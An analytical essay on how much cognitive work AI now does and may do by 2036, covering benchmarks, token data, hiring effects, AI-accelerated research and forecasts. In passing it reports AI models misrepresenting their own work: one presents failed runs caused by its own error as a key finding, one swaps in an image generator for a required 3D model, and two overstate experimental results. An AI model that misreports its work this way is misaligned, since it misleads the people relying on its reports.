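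This seems right, and it is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than Smil's 50 to 75 years, but it addresses only one of his two causes. In David's account, getting electricity to factories took less time than working out how to design factories around it and then waiting for the old buildings to wear out. Similarly, a law firm can install a model in an afternoon and still bill by the hour, train juniors on work the model now does, and require a partner to read every page.

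How much this slows things down depends partly on whether old firms have to change or new ones can replace them. Cowen expects a lot of replacement. He describes a class of well-schooled London professionals in law, finance and consulting who have prospered by following the rules, and predicts that people obsessed with AI will outcompete them or their companies. Even so, he imagines it taking 20 or 25 years for perhaps two-thirds of them to lose their position. Davidson guesses that AI would spread through nearly all economic tasks much faster, in about ten years. That is about a third of the time American manufacturers took to switch to electric motors. He could still be right, but the industrial record counts against him, so anyone who shares his view needs evidence from software.

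### When machines can also do the new work

In each of these episodes, somebody still had to direct the machine. A weaver watched the looms and a farmer steered the tractor. Engines lowered the price of physical work, which made the thinking that went with it more valuable. Sequoia's essay opens with a ride in a Waymo, a driverless taxi, and presents it as two revolutions in one vehicle. The taxi moves two tonnes of metal through San Francisco and also decides where to steer, which is the job earlier machines left to people.

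Sequoia replies to those who say "this time is different" that machines have taken over uniquely human skills before, such as making fire and tools. Autor and Thompson agree that this is nothing new, but they see a difference in how machines now acquire their skills. Until recently, a programmer had to spell out every step of a task in advance. That ruled out many tasks that people do well but cannot explain, such as riding a bicycle or making a persuasive argument. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in 1966, "we know more than we can tell". Modern AI learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down.

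This matters because displaced workers could move into those tasks. When a new occupation appeared, employers trained people for it because building a machine to do it would have taken much longer or been impossible. If an AI model can learn the new job as quickly as a person and do it for less, inventing new jobs no longer creates work for people. The finding that 60% of workers are in specialties invented since 1940 would then be evidence only about a period when machines could not learn.

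Autor and Thompson do not think this is inevitable. They consider it a fallacy that the supply of new expertise for people to master is limited, and think people may find work deciding which problems AI should solve or applying its output to particular cases. But they also describe a future in which human labour is no longer scarce and most people have nothing to sell. Workers currently receive about 60% of the value that industrialised economies produce, so which future arrives matters greatly for wages and for whoever owns the machines. Chess gives some reason to doubt that partnerships between people and machines will last. Teams of people and computers beat either alone for a while, until the computers improved so much that the people had nothing to add.

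The two economists are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050. A ten-year forecast made now extends to 2036, beyond the period they feel sure about.

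## How much cognitive work do machines do today?

Test scores suggest that machines could already do a good part of many office jobs, but employment and output figures show only small changes. Both can be right, because companies are slow to rearrange their work around a new technology.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could take over its employees' work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, had about as much information as a new employee would, and got one attempt with no help. Epoch scored the output against the requirements it would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the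 task over to the model.

In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%. Epoch tested their successors a month later, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor.

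Partial credit explains most of the gap between an average score of 82% and no acceptable work at all. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one. If the chances are independent, the model meets all ten only 14% of the time (0.82^10). To meet all ten in four reports out of five, it would need about a 98% chance on each. This is only an illustration, because real mistakes tend to cluster. Other tests show the same gap, though. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a set of 91 knowledge-work tasks on which Claude Fable 5 beat every other model but fully solved only 3%.

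Some of the mistakes were also hard to spot. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra gave them too low a limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A manager who only skimmed the write-up could easily have passed the error on.

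The models' failure on every task slightly understates their usefulness, because Epoch had already dropped a task they could do. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once machines can do them will always make machines look less useful than they are. The sample is also small, with eleven tasks from one research group.

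### Why one test gives 41% and another 86%

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that clients paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it includes 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, from architecture to video animation, worth more than $140,000 in total. Human judges compare the AI's work with the paid professional's and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good, so a nearly finished animation gets no credit.

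When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects. By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026). Some of the rise came from better equipment and more time. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the right software, while Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

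The value of such a score to a client depends on the price. Clients had paid an average of $600 for these projects, and the Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 on each. Suppose a client always tries the model first and hires a freelancer when it fails. With a 15.8% success rate and the full $150 spent each time, the average cost is $655 ($150 plus 84.2% of $600), so hiring the freelancer straight away would be cheaper. With a 41.3% success rate and the same spending, the average cost falls to $502, about a sixth less than hiring the freelancer straight away. These averages exclude the cost of paying someone to check the model's work.

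It is still difficult to avoid having people check AI work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human judges, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed only 6.25%. One project required a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude, so it made the picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the design file and inspect the 3D model to catch this, and current AI agents are still poor at using design software.

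GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic office tasks, gives much higher scores. Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the best model in February 2026 won or tied 74% of the time. More recently, Mercor, a company that builds AI tests, lists Grok 4.6 at 86.0% on GDPval's public tasks but 61.8% on Mercor's own extended version. Fable 5 scored lower than Grok on the public tasks (78.6%) but higher on the extended version (65.3%), possibly because some developers have trained their models on work that resembles the public tasks. If so, the extended version is the better guide.

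GDPval's tasks took professionals about 7 hours on average, and the Remote Labor Index's projects took about 29. The Remote Labor Index is harder for AI models, probably more because of the kind of output it requires than the length of its projects. The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded on long projects at least as often as on short ones. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing in ordinary office files, whereas the Remote Labor Index leans towards drawings, video and 3D models, because its designers needed work that judges could assess by looking or listening.

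Neither test is a fair sample of cognitive labour, because the worker receives complete instructions and never has to ask the client what they meant. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that very high scores would lead people to delegate and check more, but would not eliminate whole professions. Mollick (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but adding that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

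Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think a representative sample would be the wrong goal. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where expert work is extremely valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, so they test only those fields. The best model scores 12%. This approach may well be right for valuing AI companies, but it doesn't help measure the machine share, because it leaves out fields such as government and insurance that employ a great many people to do cognitive work.

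### Two-thirds of the tokens, a quarter of the requests

Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much work machines do, because a person who asks a chatbot to polish one email a day counts the same as a programmer who keeps ten agents running.

Token counts are more informative. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that gives millions of people access to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's tokens. OpenRouter processed 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 and 483 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026. Over the same year, the share of tokens from agentic responses, in which the model ends its turn by calling on other software to run code or change a file, rose from 8.5% to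 76.8%.

The amount of useful work cannot have grown 23-fold, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. In a sample from the summer and autumn of 2026, coding and agent tasks each made up a third of OpenRouter's tokens. An average coding request used about 61,000 tokens and an average agent request 48,000, compared with 9,500 for other requests. These averages imply that coding and agent tasks together made up only about a quarter of requests. OpenRouter also suits programmers who want to switch between models, so its customers probably write more code than most AI users.

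A response can count as agentic whether or not a machine has replaced anybody. The term covers an agent that edits a spreadsheet while its owner watches and one that works alone all night. Some AI use also creates work for people. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

Machines have advanced furthest in software, and OpenAI is an extreme case. Its coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026). If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, machines do 76% of the work there by quantity (3.1 out of 4.1). Their share of the tasks that engineers did before agents could be much lower, because agents are cheap enough to run many tests and experiments that nobody would have paid an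 engineer to run. Other companies are likely to be well behind, since OpenAI's engineers have better access to its models than anyone else and strong reasons to use them.

### Fewer openings for beginners

Any effect on jobs should show up first in hiring, because leaving a post unfilled is easier than dismissing someone. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They attributed this mainly to reduced hiring and found no widespread displacement of workers.

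A 19% gap is large for the people affected but small as a share of all work. Suppose people of that age would normally hold 8% of the jobs in the exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among them is about 1.5% of those jobs, and a smaller share of the pay, since beginners earn less.

The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in October. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no visible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak labour market is hard on beginners whatever the cause, so some of the American and French gaps may have nothing to do with AI.

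Borri and colleagues tried to get round this problem by comparing companies. They measured how each company's share price moved in weeks when the use of AI agents grew quickly, after removing overall stock market movements, and treated companies whose shares did relatively well in those weeks as more exposed to agents. They then looked at 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. Before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, in September 2025, the more exposed companies advertised jobs at much the same pace as the rest. Over the six months after the release, a company one standard deviation more exposed than average (more exposed than roughly five in six companies) had 4.7% slower growth in job advertisements. The slowdown was concentrated in junior posts, and advertised wages did not fall.

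This is the best evidence so far that agents in particular reduce hiring. Oddly, the estimated effect across the whole period was largest in health companies, although agents are best known for writing software. The method compares companies with one another, so it cannot show whether the total number of jobs fell. For the argument about markets, it may be more interesting that share prices predicted hiring at all. This suggests that investors were already sorting companies by how agents would affect them, whether or not they judged the size of the effect correctly.

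Layoffs add little to the total. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 0.13% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It also leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring graduates. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied.

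Output has changed even less. Apollo, an investment firm, looked for signs of AI in the accounts of 493 companies outside big tech. Its chief economist found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were both flat, as Linford (2026) reports in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*. Margins would be expected to stay flat if competition passed the savings on to customers, but the lack of growth in revenue per worker is harder to explain. Falling prices could hide some extra output, and so could workers who finish early and don't take on more, but a large change in output per worker would probably have shown up in these accounts.

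### A rough range

None of these figures directly measures the share of cognitive work that machines do, so any estimate relies partly on guesses. This one treats software separately and assumes that software work earns 10% of all pay for cognitive labour, and that writing, testing and fixing code makes up half of software work. If agents do 40% to 100% of that coding work, machines do 20% to 50% of software tasks. Outside software, the low guess is that 5% of workers hand over 10% of their tasks, or 0.5% of non-software tasks. The high guess is that a third of workers hand over 15%, or 5% of non-software tasks.

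| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' share of software tasks (10% of pay) | 20% | 50% |
| Machines' share of other cognitive tasks (90% of pay) | 0.5% | 5% |
| Machine share of the original tasks | 2.5% | 9.5% |

So machines probably do between 2% and 10% of the original tasks. The high guess is hard to reconcile with Apollo's figures. If machines had taken over 9.5% of people's tasks and people had used the free time as productively as before, output per worker would be about 10% higher (1 divided by 0.905). The lower half of the range therefore looks more likely, at least outside technology companies.

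The result depends heavily on the guesses. If software's share of the pay is 5% instead of 10%, the range becomes 1.5% to 7%. The estimate also leaves out the time people spend supervising machines, and counting that time would lower it. It applies better to rich countries than to the world as a whole.

The quantity of machine work is even less certain. If OpenRouter handled 2% of the world's tokens in September 2026, the world used about 24 quadrillion tokens in 27 days. If a billion people each do 160 hours of cognitive work a month, and an hour of that work takes a machine a million tokens, then machines did the equivalent of 24 billion hours of work and people did 160 billion. On these assumptions, machines did 13% of the total. Their share would be 60% if an hour of human work took 100,000 tokens, and 1.5% if it took ten million. Nobody knows the right number of tokens per hour of human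 work, and it differs between tasks such as a translation and a week of debugging.

The share of spending is the easiest to estimate. Davidson estimated that the world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour. If half of that pays for cognitive work, customers would have to spend about $250 billion a year on AI that does such work for machines to reach 1% of cognitive spending.

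## Could machines do most cognitive labour within ten years?

If machines now do between 2% and 10% of the original tasks, their share has to grow by between 17% and 38% a year to reach half by the end of 2036. That looks modest compared with AI's progress on tests, where one well-known measure is rising tenfold a year. People who expect the change soon mostly extrapolate from such measures. Sceptics answer that companies hand work over to AI much more slowly than models improve, and that better models do not remove every reason for the delay.

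### Doubling every 3.6 months

The time horizon, which is rising tenfold a year, is the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon typically takes much less than two hours to complete a two-hour task, because models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

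The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, and 27 hours has to double 6.2 times to reach that. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 22 months, until September 2028. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, it takes about 43 months, until the middle of 2030. At either rate, models would have an even chance of finishing a year-long software project well before 2036.

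Errors in the horizons hardly affect these dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the results.

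Some doublings are harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth took relatively little improvement in ability. Above 30 minutes, each doubling added about the same difficulty. That supports the extrapolation, but only over the range that METR's tasks covered. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

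The pace could also fall. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR updated its method in January 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards the attempts that work. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. No slowdown had appeared by November, when the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The trend must slow eventually, because another ten years of it would bring the horizon to almost 150 million years of one person's work.

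### Why a time horizon is not a machine share

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who post METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The tasks it tests come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

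If every field improves at the same rate, a field whose horizon is a hundredth of the software horizon is only 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the current pace and almost four at the older one. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. But the comparison works only where somebody can measure success, and METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

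AI may be improving more slowly at work without checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. METR has begun to test judgement as well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

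The 50% success rate creates a separate problem, which is that an employer has to find out which tasks a model can do reliably. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could hand them over entirely, so a 50% success rate can be more useful than it would be if every task had an even chance of success.

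AI agents look less capable in OpenAI's records of its own research than in METR's tests. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a finished model. The figures come from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

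*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same report to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 inside Google. For the same models, extrapolating from METR's chart gives a length 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Naam concludes that forecasters should stop relying on tests now that data from real work exist.

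The conclusion is too strong, because some real requests are impossible for anyone to fulfil. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed at most 80% of the time. Naam acknowledges this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. Still, a gap this large suggests that the clean tasks in METR's tests make AI look considerably more reliable than it is at ordinary work.

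### Does AI already speed up AI research?

The extrapolations above assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, but it could improve faster if AI did more of the research. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

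The figure fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders cannot determine the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

For AI to double the overall rate of AI progress, it would have to multiply researchers' labour by much more than two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' labour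 and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.

Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. The two estimates are strikingly close, but the calculation starts from the uncertain doubling and uses a very simple formula, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

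By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code without significantly speeding up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements can be true if AI now does work that people would otherwise have done but doesn't speed up the whole process. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a change since October.

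Models do much worse when they have to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

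These findings are compatible if AI speeds up coding and experiments while people supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of labour. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

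AI could take over AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for an explosion. Better AI supplies more research labour, but testing the resulting ideas may have to wait for computing power. The doubling at Anthropic is evidence against some economists' expectation that this bottleneck would slow progress immediately, though the bottleneck could still do so later. The ten-year claim does not require an explosion, because even at the older, slower pace, horizons would grow more than a hundred-thousandfold by 2036.

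### From capable machines to changed companies

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in AI's abilities. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will end in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

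In programming, the time people spend reviewing code can limit the gain from automating the writing of it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people had to review it all. Suppose a team spends 60 hours writing code and 40 reviewing it. If agents write the code instantly, the team can finish at most two and a half times as much in the same 100 hours. If the agents' code also takes twice as long to review, the team can finish at most 25% more than it did without them.

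Unwritten knowledge is harder to give a model than code. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee or freelancer, who doesn't already know the project, could do in two hours. An experienced accountant may know that one client always sends the wrong spreadsheet first and that another's March figures need checking. A model can learn such things only if somebody tells it or gives it access to years of messages. Some companies will do this quickly, but others will worry about confidentiality or never get round to it.

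Laws that require a human signature may limit the share of cognitive labour done by machines less than people expect, because signing takes hardly any time. A law that requires doctors or auditors to examine each case properly preserves far more human labour. Governments could also slow AI development itself, and some forecasts of very fast progress rest on the explicit assumption that they won't.

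Chips and power limit how many tasks machines can do at once. By the rough figures used earlier, people do about 160 billion hours of cognitive work a month, and the world uses about 27 quadrillion tokens a month. Doing half of those hours by machine would take about three times today's tokens if an hour of work takes a million tokens, and about thirty times if it takes ten million. Either increase looks achievable in ten years, even though power stations and chip factories take years to build.

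The cost per token matters as well. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. If the world pays a billion people $25 trillion a year for cognitive labour, each earns about $100 per working day. Using AI as those researchers do would cost up to 230 times as much. Most office work needs far less computing, but a model that can do a job may still be too expensive to use.

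People who expect rapid change reply that AI will remove these obstacles itself. If it became better than the best experts at virtually everything, it could also review the code, interview the accountant about the clients and redesign the company. New companies without old habits could replace those that didn't adapt. Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity, but people had to plan the new factories, whereas AI this capable could plan the changes itself.

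The reply is convincing about obstacles that consist of cognitive work, but much less so about permission, trust and construction. It also requires AI to become a reliable reviewer before companies can let it do the reviewing, and the AI judge built for the Remote Labor Index passed almost three times as many projects as people did. Until AI reviews more reliably, using more of it gives people more work to check.

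### Forecasts and their milestones

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they expect that during 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They expect this largely because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast in November, expects this to take longer.

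In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Their dates assume that this happens before 2100. A forecaster who gives a median of 2050 on that assumption, but sees a 20% chance that it will not happen this century, puts the overall chance by 2050 at 40%, not 50%.

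*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares older surveys with forecasts on the website Metaculus.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
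| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, as reported by Sarma and colleagues | "Weak" and "strong" AGI, defined by tests of ability | About 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, following an intelligence explosion | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if this century |
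| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if this century |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The dates in the last two rows are 69 years apart, though both come from the same survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Much of the gap probably comes from asking about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. They attribute this gap to the time needed for deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider whether full automation was feasible, not whether it had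 been adopted.

Different milestones do not fully explain the gap between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is, if anything, easier to reach than the one Lifland and colleagues use, since beating nine professionals in ten is easier than beating the best. Yet the institute's median dates are about twenty years later. Its panel answered before METR's report appeared, which may explain some of the difference. But Erdil's dates are from late November, and Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

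These milestones differ from the claim that machines will do more than 50% of cognitive labour. Most are stricter in one way, because they require AI to be good at every task or occupation, and machines could do most cognitive labour while still being bad at some of it. Most are also looser, because they concern what AI can do, not how much companies use it. To reach 50% by the end of 2036, AI probably has to be able to do most cognitive work by about 2031, leaving five years for adoption. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of meeting that 2031 date, and that companies would then have a 50% chance of adopting it in time, should give the whole claim a 25% chance. That is high enough to matter a great deal to an investor.

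### How earlier forecasts have fared

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions, including finding the right algorithms (60%), building cheap, capable robots (60%) and producing enough chips and power (46%). This method easily gives low answers. Even if each condition had a 90% chance, the product would be only 35%. Cognitive labour mostly does not need robots, but leaving them out raises the result only to 0.7%.

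The lowest of the ten estimates was a 16% chance that running such an AI would cost less than $25 per hour of human work replaced. In this year's Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on projects that took professionals about 29 hours. Counting its failures, that limit works out to about $33 per hour of successful work. At the later model's success rate of 41.3%, it would be about $13. The 16% estimate now looks too pessimistic, though the forecast may still turn out right, because the index covers freelance digital projects rather than all human labour.

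Forecasts of very fast progress have also missed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review by two of the scenario's co-writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that figure to 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a standard programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

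More cautious forecasters have mostly had to move their dates earlier. AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a software time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and a month later she called this an underestimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original prediction, although METR had by then switched to harder tasks. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

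Even forecasters who follow the subject full-time change their minds quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, partly because he cut the time horizon he thought it required from three years to one. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the same three forecasters doubted that any particular horizon corresponded to automated coding, and began to use researchers' productivity and company revenue as well. Under their most aggressive model at the time, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the speedup they now infer from METR's report.

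## Would automating most cognitive labour make the economy grow much faster?

If machines did most cognitive labour by the end of 2036, bonds and the stock market as a whole would respond only indirectly. Long-term interest rates depend on how fast people expect the economy to grow, and the total value of shares depends on profits. If growth stayed close to 2% a year, bond investors who had ignored the machines would have lost very little. Economists' estimates of the effect range from less than 1% of extra productivity over a decade to an economy that doubles every year.

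### Counting chips as workers

A country needs about twenty years to raise and educate a worker, but a company can copy a trained AI model onto another chip in minutes. If AI can fully replace workers, the supply of labour can grow as fast as the supply of chips.

In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham works out how this would affect output. He starts with 100 million AI workers, each equal to one person, because the world will probably have the equivalent of about 100 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030. He assumes that they all work in the United States and that their number doubles every year. He uses the standard formula in which output is proportional to labour^(2/3) × capital^(1/3), where two-thirds is labour's share of income. Doubling labour while capital stays fixed therefore raises output by 59% (2^(2/3) = 1.59), although Cunningham's draft mistakenly gives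 the increase as one-third.

Growth would start lower than that, because people would at first make up most of the workforce. With 160 million human workers, the total workforce would grow from 260 million to 360 million in the first year, raising output by 24%. Output would grow by 34% in the second year and 43% in the third. Some of the extra output would pay for more factories and power stations, so capital would grow too, and output would eventually come close to doubling every year until land, energy or minerals ran short.

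Automated research would add a second source of growth. In a well-known model by the economist Charles Jones, the long-run growth rate of productivity is proportional to the growth rate of research labour. If research labour doubled every year instead of growing by 5%, productivity would grow 20 times as fast, for example, about 20% a year instead of 1%.

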